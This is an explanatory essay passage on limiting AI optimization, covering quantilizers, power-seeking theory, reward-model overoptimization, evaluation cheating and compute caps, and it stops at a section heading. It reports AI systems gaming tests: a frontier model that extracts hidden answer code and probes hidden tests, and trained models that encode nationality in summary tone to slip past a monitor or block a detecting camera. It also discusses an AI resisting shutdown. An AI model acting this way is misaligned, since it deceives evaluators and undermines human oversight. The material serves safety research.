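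The estimate is hard to make. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 designs are disastrous, a laboratory would have to test about 30,000 random designs and find no disasters. It could not test that many molecules for harm in patients. For a system that writes email or edits files, human reviewers could check that many samples, but they would miss any harm they didn't recognize.

A generator that imitates chemists can also make mistakes that no person would make, and a quantilizer with a small q may select those mistakes if they score well. Human behavior isn't automatically safe either. People commit fraud, take reckless risks and cut corners, and some of the highest-scoring human actions score highly for that reason.

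Breadth limits can help here because they improve the base distribution. If the operator removes an action entirely, its base probability is zero, so the quantilizer will never select it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the service's usual plans would cause a disaster while it has a laboratory account, but only 1 in 10,000 would without the account. Removing the account would let the operator optimize harder, selecting from the top 1% of plans instead of the top 10%, while keeping the same 1% limit on the chance of disaster.

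The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer escapes Armstrong's objection. MIRI argues that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegation to a maximizer is rare under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. *Embedded Agency* is less optimistic about systems that improve themselves or build new ones, since a quantilizer has no special reason to give its successor the same rule. Both claims can be true. If only 1 in 10,000 base actions would create an unrestrained successor, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of creating one at each decision. But people in computational chemistry start optimization programs every day, so this kind of delegation wouldn't be rare in the drug-design service.

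### Doing better than the people it imitates

The limit on bad outcomes also applies to good ones. If chemists would propose a certain outstanding molecule once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer could return it every time if the molecule scored highest. The quantilizer can't distinguish a brilliant idea from a disastrous one when both are rare and score highly, so it limits them equally.

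This leaves a useful range of tasks. If the score is a good guide, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 regularly produces work as good as people's best 1% of attempts, and it can do so at a computer's speed. That might be enough for a laboratory that needs a solid candidate from a familiar family of molecules, but it is little help in finding a kind of drug no chemist would think of.

*When to use quantilization* lists the conditions a task has to meet. A moderate improvement on human performance must be enough. People must have put everything important into either the score or their example behavior, and the system mustn't reduce the frequency of rare, enormous benefits that the score misses. The score must also rise enough toward the top to justify departing from imitation. Carey considered it an open question whether any task important enough to change the course of AI development meets them all.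 LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for agents that act over many steps, but too harsh for a system that returns one molecule at a time, since sampling is enough to build a quantilizer in that case.

### Power-seeking without maximization

MIRI hoped that quantilizers would avoid seizing resources, because a distribution based on human behavior would give such bizarre plans low probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a system becomes safe just by not maximizing. In the paper, "power" means the ability to reach many different outcomes, which a system usually keeps by staying in operation.

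Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player's character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the top score in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximizer survives under most of the possible goals, because staying alive makes more outcomes available.

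Turner and Tadepalli extend this argument to any *retargetable* decision rule. Suppose that for every goal that leads the system to a small set of outcomes, n ways of rearranging the scores would lead it to a larger set instead. If all these rearranged goals are different, at least n times as many goals favor the larger set. Maximizers meet this condition, and so does a system that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random, but a system that always walks into the ghost doesn't.

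*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats quantilization as one of the rules in this family, but gives the quantilizer a uniform base distribution, in which every available outcome is equally likely. This removes the information that was supposed to make the quantilizer safe. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer that picks from the top third of this distribution always takes the highest-scoring outcome, as a maximizer would.

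A distribution based on human behavior can give a very different result. Suppose that people in the system's position would accept being switched off 999 times out of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then resists at most 10% of the time, whatever its goal. That rate is still alarming, but it comes from the base distribution, not from the number of outcomes that survival makes possible. But people often gather money, allies and influence because these are useful for many purposes. A quantilizer could pick from the most ambitious 1% of such plans without doing anything unusual under its base distribution.

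The theorem is also based on a count of possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge their results don't prove that anyone will build a system that seeks power over the world. But they suspect that better training methods make systems more retargetable. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores the whole level can be sent to many places, which makes it more useful and more likely to keep its options open.

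### Quantilizing when the reward is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied Taylor's idea to systems that learn from rewards. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. A robot that seeks the highest reported reward will stay in the shower.

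Their quantilizing agent first wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose reported reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. If there are many ways to earn a high reward and only one faulty shower, it will probably pick a useful state.

Suppose there are 10,000 states, 10 of which report false rewards, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that high true rewards are common, so that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. If the agent picks at random among states with a reported reward of at least 0.968, at least 316 states qualify. At worst, 10 of these have a true reward of 0, so the agent has at least a 96.8% chance of a true reward of 0.968 or more. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94, at most about 0.06 less than an agent that knew the true rewards would get. Under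 the same conditions, the agents that tried to maximize reward could lose nearly everything.

Here the agent needs no human examples, because its base distribution is uniform over states. The method relies on the assumption that good states are plentiful instead of on a trusted human distribution. That assumption is strong for drug discovery, where very few molecules work. The simple version also requires that the agent can remain in any state, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely true outside toy problems.

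When the agent has to keep moving, picking at random among high-reward policies isn't enough, because hundreds of them might all get their reward from the same shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore require that the policies get their rewards from separate sets of states. They say this general version is impractical because it would have to estimate the value of every possible policy.

### Tests with human demonstrations

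Carey's conference paper tested quantilization on three simple games, using recordings of people playing. The program ranked the recordings by a flawed score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate only those. For comparison, one system imitated all the recordings and another used reinforcement learning to maximize the flawed score.

In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, but the flawed score rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded it for leaning. The third game, Video Pinball, used the normal game score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the designers wanted a high score without this trick.

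In all three games, the maximizers exploited the flaw and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better than the maximizers. In Hopper, a quantilizer trained on the top 1% of recordings also did substantially better than plain imitation, but training on larger fractions helped little. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Video Pinball was the only game for which the theory gave a useful guarantee, so the theory didn't predict where quantilization would work best. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates a true quantilizer and is trained on only a sample of the base distribution. The amount of data may also have mattered, since there were 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, and 1% of 380 is about four games. A small q therefore leaves the system with fewer examples to learn from, which the theory doesn't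 take into account.

### Aspirations instead of a score to maximize

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) try to fill the main gap in satisficing. They give the system an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable results measured on several scales. For example, a person might ask for a total of ten apples and oranges at no more than one euro each. The system doesn't combine these measures into a single score, and it doesn't treat extra fruit as better.

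The algorithm works out which totals are still possible from each situation, then chooses actions that keep an acceptable total possible. Suppose a system has to buy ten pieces of fruit from two shops, and the first has six pieces and the second has eight. It has to buy between two and six pieces in the first shop, because buying only one would leave nine to buy in the second. If it buys five in the first shop, its new aspiration for the second is five.

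Any number from two to six leads to success, so the system can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom for safety rules that favor more conservative behavior. Their method deliberately lets the designer define how to choose among acceptable options, which a plain threshold leaves undefined. Unlike general quantilization, the method is also practical to compute, because the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

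However, the guarantee covers only the average result. A system could meet an aspiration of ten pieces of fruit by buying none half the time and twenty the other half. A narrower aspiration wouldn't prevent this, so the designer would need a safety rule against large variation. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the environment, and it requires that the system always know its situation and never return to an earlier one.

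An aspiration-based system is guaranteed to do its job on average if its model is right, but it doesn't limit harms that the model leaves out. A quantilizer limits those harms relative to its base distribution, but it may fail at the job. Designers could try to combine the two approaches, since Dima and colleagues allow any procedure for proposing candidate actions, including random draws from typical human behavior. But their algorithm then adjusts the candidates' probabilities to meet the aspiration, which could make a rare action much more likely. Taylor's guarantee on harm wouldn't apply unless designers also capped that increase.

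## What happens when a flawed objective is optimized harder

A quantilizer's guarantee covers every possible flaw in a score, but it doesn't help an operator decide how hard to optimize a particular score. To find out, someone has to optimize the score by increasing amounts and measure the real result each time. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with language models. The real result usually improves at first, then levels off, and often gets worse.

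### A reward model in place of human judges

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The score is a proxy for people's opinions. Checking those opinions throughout training would take a huge number of new comparisons.

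Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a large reward model. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

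One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the winner was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model only approximates human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture this source of error. Results for single questions also vary widely, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

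### The shape of the curve

To measure the amount of optimization, the researchers used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization, then

KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if a model stops giving answers that made up half of its original probability and gives each of the others twice as often, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

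Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. The second formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

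The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at

d = α / 2β,

where the gold score is α² / 4β. The table works through an example with the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
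| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Six samples give about three-quarters of the possible gain. With 24 million samples, the selected answers are no better than a single random one. Under this formula, stopping at half the distance that maximizes the score gives 75% of the peak score, whatever the coefficients, so an operator who stops early gives up fairly little.

Overshooting the peak is also much easier to avoid with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning, because the distance d grows very slowly with the number of samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled d.

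The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that larger models don't necessarily overoptimize sooner. But the researchers compared only these two sizes, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

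Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so a KL limit of 10 nats can be strict for one method and loose for another.

Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model but have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods.

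### Penalties and early stopping

Developers can limit intensity during training by stopping early or by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, training maximizes

average proxy score − w × KL divergence from the original model.

The weight w sets the strength of the limit. Early in training, small changes bring large gains in score that outweigh the penalty. Later, each further nat of divergence raises the score less, and training settles where the gain no longer exceeds the added penalty.

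In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Developers can also improve the proxy as they go by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. If the same distance is split into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula gives an extra gold score of βd log k. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. For the drug service, this approach would mean having chemists test each batch of molecules and retraining the predictor before continuing.

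### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits the average change in a model's answers, so a model can make one extremely rare answer vastly more common with little penalty, as long as it still gives that answer only occasionally. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can let a model score highly on the proxy without doing better on the true objective when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed when their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

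To raise its average score by 10 using answers that the proxy overrates by t, a model has to give those answers a fraction 10/t of the time. The table compares two invented error distributions, a heavy-tailed one where the original chance of an error above t is 1/t³ and a light-tailed one where that chance is e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of error exploited | How often the model exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
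|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 answers | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 answers | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero as the model exploits rarer and larger errors. Almost all of its answers stay the same, so the higher average score brings no benefit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would prevent this because it can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely, whereas the overrated answers in the bottom row become about ten trillion times as likely.

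The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues expect training with a fixed penalty weight to more often increase both the score and the divergence. They consider failure likely when developers hold the divergence at a set value and the errors are heavy-tailed.

To look for heavy tails, a developer can score many answers from the original model and compare the highest scores with those expected from a bell curve or an exponential distribution. If the tail is heavy, the gap between the real and expected scores grows toward the top of the ranking. The *Hill estimator*, which estimates a tail's thickness from its largest values, should also stay roughly constant as the developer varies how many of those values it uses. Ordinary sampling rarely reaches the most extreme answers, so the developer should also search for them deliberately.

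Kwa and colleagues applied these tests to two open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal on 16,000 answers from a chatbot but were more ambiguous on random strings of text. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modestly higher scores. The original chatbot was very unlikely to write those strings, so a version that gave the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original by about 13 nats (measured by KL divergence) and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

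These tests examine scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, but having people check the highest-scoring answers would give stronger evidence. If a few answers had enormous scores and people found nothing special about them, the developer would have good reason to distrust a KL penalty. Capping the score would remove the heavy tail, but it can create a new flaw. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would get no extra penalty for making a very large loss even larger.

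Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving true quality, provided that it has no upper limit. Yet gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because errors and quality are related. For example, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimization may then produce answers so long that they are worse.

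### Finding the point at which to stop

Developers who can measure the true reward on a sample can look for its peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as selection increases under best-of-n and some similar methods, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If a developer finds a peak, selecting harder will not lead to a higher one.

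Their remedy is to *hedge*, or choose less confidently among the samples. The system draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(λ × proxy score).

At λ = 0, every sample has the same chance of being returned, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The HedgeTune program looks for the value of λ at which more selection would neither raise nor lower the true reward. At that value, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the returned answers.

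In one test, the researchers made a proxy that agreed with the true reward except in the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where the relationship was reversed. Starting at about 50 samples, hedging gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Hedging also avoided the usual decline in tests with small reward models trained on noisy comparisons. If the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

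HedgeTune needs a set of true scores for a one-time calibration. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are all limited.
2. The objective itself is only a proxy for what the developer wants.
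3. Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on how the extreme errors compare with the extremes of the true goal.
4. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can make that comparison beforehand.

They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, either by stopping it early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. They expect that without such a limit, capable agents will eventually resist human control.

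This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and the mathematical results behind its third step cover only particular families of distributions. It is also weaker against a system whose results people can measure. A chemist can test some of a drug generator's molecules even though nobody can write a formula for a good drug. But the argument is hard to answer when mistakes take years to appear or are irreversible. In that case, a developer who can't locate the breaking point also can't know whether the proposed safety margin is wide enough. The 75% result suggests that a wide margin may be practical, if the same curve applies.

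Developers do know how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used this to derive a ceiling on improvement. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A system trained on M comparisons, with a KL budget of K nats, can improve average quality by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

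where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 10,000, the ceiling stops rising at about 9.9 nats. With 100 times as much data, it stops at about 14.5. Developers who want to optimize a little harder may therefore need a great deal more data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A developer can use the formula to identify when further movement has stopped being useful, but not when it becomes harmful. Estimating p for a real system is also difficult.

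### Cheating in a frontier model

Much more capable models now exploit flaws in tests that look more objective than a reward model's scores. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

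METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often on METR's standard setup than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which it cheated as failures, as METR usually does. The estimate rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR discarded those attempts, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos,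 so whether Sol looks ordinary or far ahead of its rivals depends largely on how METR counts cheating.

The results show that flawed proxies are still a problem in recent systems, but they don't show that harder optimization caused the cheating, because METR didn't compare versions of Sol trained by different amounts. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the cheating rate. Capping the score wouldn't have helped, since each attempt already counted only as a success or a failure.

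METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers can penalize the cheating they catch, but this also favors cheating they don't catch.

### Shortening the planning horizon

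*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent some kinds of cheating without having to detect them. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, rather than how strongly training selects for a high score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it:

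immediate reward + expected future rewards.

An agent can therefore learn to take a useless or harmful step now because it makes a later score easier to get. MONA instead gives each action credit for

immediate reward + an overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or another AI system, approves an action based on how useful it seems likely to be later. The approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer recognizes in advance.

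Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests that its program could pass without solving the problem. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for later success. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

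The second task was to review invented loan applications. The model first summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model didn't use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

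In the third task, an agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the round when it detected a block in the hole. Agents trained to plan further ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and collect the reward for both. The MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. With less accurate approval from the overseer, it needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task, but some settings still gave good performance without cheating.

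MONA can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. Cheating can also return if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on loan decisions by a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary. Training can also overoptimize the approval itself, so a MONA agent may still need a KL penalty or early stopping.

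MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37," which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a mistake until they saw how well it worked. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so giving up such moves has no benefit. When the reward may be wrong, a surprising strategy could be brilliant or harmful, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

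The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and for the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. The results show that the method can work, but not what drawbacks it would have in a long project. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to judge. They don't recommend it for today's systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first, in line with Google DeepMind's broader approach.

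### Overoptimization in narrow systems

The agent in the camera task could only push blocks around a grid, yet it learned to cheat. Limiting a system's breadth doesn't remove overoptimization, because the score for a narrow task can still be inaccurate.

Restricting a system's actions can remove particular ways of cheating. A programming model can't make the tests too easy if someone else writes them, and it can't copy the expected answers if file permissions keep them out of reach. But such restrictions don't help when the output itself exploits the flaw in the objective, as with the tornado answer or a molecule that scores well only because it is large.

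Breadth limits can also contain the damage. If the drug service is only allowed to return a list, a worthless molecule with a high score wastes some of a chemist's time and materials. If the service can order its own experiments and retrain its predictor on the results, one error can affect many later decisions before anyone notices.

An intensity limit can also be easier to set for a narrow task. Chemists can test molecules from different parts of the ranking to find roughly where a higher predicted score stops meaning a better molecule. Developers of general-purpose assistants have no comparable test for everything users might ask, so Maier and colleagues have a stronger case about those systems. An operator can still restrict a general model to one job and calibrate it for that job, but has to repeat the calibration after widening the job or changing the optimization method.

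## Caps on computing power

A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model. A government can set one, whereas it can't calibrate an intensity limit for every developer and every objective. Computation is a poor guide to how strongly a system optimizes, and a fixed cap permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. But developers can estimate computation before training starts, when nobody can yet predict what the finished model will be able to do.

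### What a cap can limit

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a common level of precision.

A cap on a training run limits the total number of operations used to train a model. Each training update uses some of these operations, so the cap limits how many updates the developer can make and how far training can push the model toward a high score.

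A hardware cap limits how many chips a person or company may hold, and therefore how fast they can compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A low enough cap makes a large training run too slow to be worthwhile.

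A run-time cap limits how fast a finished model may operate. Suppose the drug-design service needs 10¹² operations to score one molecule and may use 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It can then score 10,000 molecules a second, so a search through ten billion takes about 12 days. The cap slows the search but doesn't shrink it, and the service still returns the top scorer out of ten billion. The delay does give people more time to notice a problem and step in. To shrink the search, a regulator would have to cap the total computation used for each answer.

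### Legal thresholds are not caps

Current laws use *compute thresholds*, amounts of training computation above which a developer takes on legal duties but may still train the model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classify it as having systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers can contest this classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

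Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that the EU's count of a model's computation includes pre-training (the first stage, in which the model learns from general data), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning. When regulators decide whether a distilled model (a small model trained from a large one) is general-purpose, they also count the computation used to train the large model. So a developer can't avoid the rules just by distilling a large model into a small one.

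California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the law counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and covers only models designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks and trained on broad data. A protein model trained with 10²⁷ operations would presumably fall outside it. Developers covered by the law must report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

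These laws allow a company to train a model with 10²⁷ operations if it meets its obligations, so they don't stop anyone from optimizing harder. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of such rules, also found that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to computation at run time.

### Two proposals for a ban

Aguirre would forbid any AI output that depends on more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), and any system that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. No developer had used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model when he published his essay in March 2025. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He suggests that the United States start by asking companies to pause larger training runs, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips.

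His method counts every computation that could have changed the output, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and run-time work. The count for a distilled model includes its teacher's computation. Long reasoning uses up the same allowance as training, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ operations has 10²⁶ left for any one answer. It would use those up in about 12 days at the maximum speed.

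This comes close to limiting all the selection behind an answer, but it doesn't count models that a developer trains and people then discard. Picking the highest scorer out of 100 trained models is still selection, much as best-of-n sampling is, and it can favor a model that exploits a flaw in the score.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Several existing models exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would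 have to be in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They set the caps low because nobody knows how large a training run it would take to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses this agreement as a model to examine how governments might lose their ability to restrain AI. He explains that the agreement focuses on training because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments therefore have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model than of controlling one that already exists. Existing models could keep running under the agreement because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous.

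*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four specify numbers. Two of those four are by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues. In the table, a dash means the proposal gives no number.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Speed regulated above (FLOP/s) |
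|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

### What the computation buys

Extra computation can make a system broader, more intensely optimized, or both, and a training cap leaves that choice to the developer. Aguirre expects that a developer with a fixed amount of computation might use half on a general model and half on a narrower range of tasks. The result could be superhuman at those tasks and near human level at everything else. A cap could therefore lead to narrower systems that developers optimize more intensely within their specialty.

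Caps on computing power hardly affect how hard a narrow system optimizes. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, although its training selected strongly for accurate structures. A drug-design service could likewise exploit every flaw in its efficacy predictor while using far less computation than any of these proposals would forbid. Even a cap low enough to restrict the service might reduce selection only slightly if the operator used an efficient search method such as ChemSTEP.

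In a large language model, pre-training mostly teaches the model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning then selects for behavior that earns a reward, and a flawed objective causes most of its harm at this stage. A cap counts operations in both stages alike, even though fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much computation as pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 1% would be about 4 × 10²², well within the separate limit of 10²³ that Scher and colleagues set for further training. Inspectors could still refuse such a run, but the cap wouldn't prevent it. The limit would restrict reinforcement learning more if developers kept increasing the share of computation they devote to it.

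Developers can also move selection from training to run time. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to build a leading model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, or letting a model compute for longer than would normally be efficient when it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that models use about four times as much computation at run time as in training, and recommends counting both. If that ratio is typical, a rule that counts only training computation covers about a fifth of the total. However, most run-time computation probably serves separate customers and doesn't make any one answer more heavily selected. Aguirre's cap on the computation behind each output would therefore limit selection better than a cap on the annual total.

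Supporters of caps know that computation is an imperfect measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of a finished model can't cover every risk it might pose. These are good reasons to cap computation for the largest general models, whose abilities have usually grown with it. But computation still isn't a good measure of how hard a system optimizes, and a regulator who mainly wants to prevent overoptimization would learn more from the length of the reinforcement learning and the number of candidates searched.

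### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

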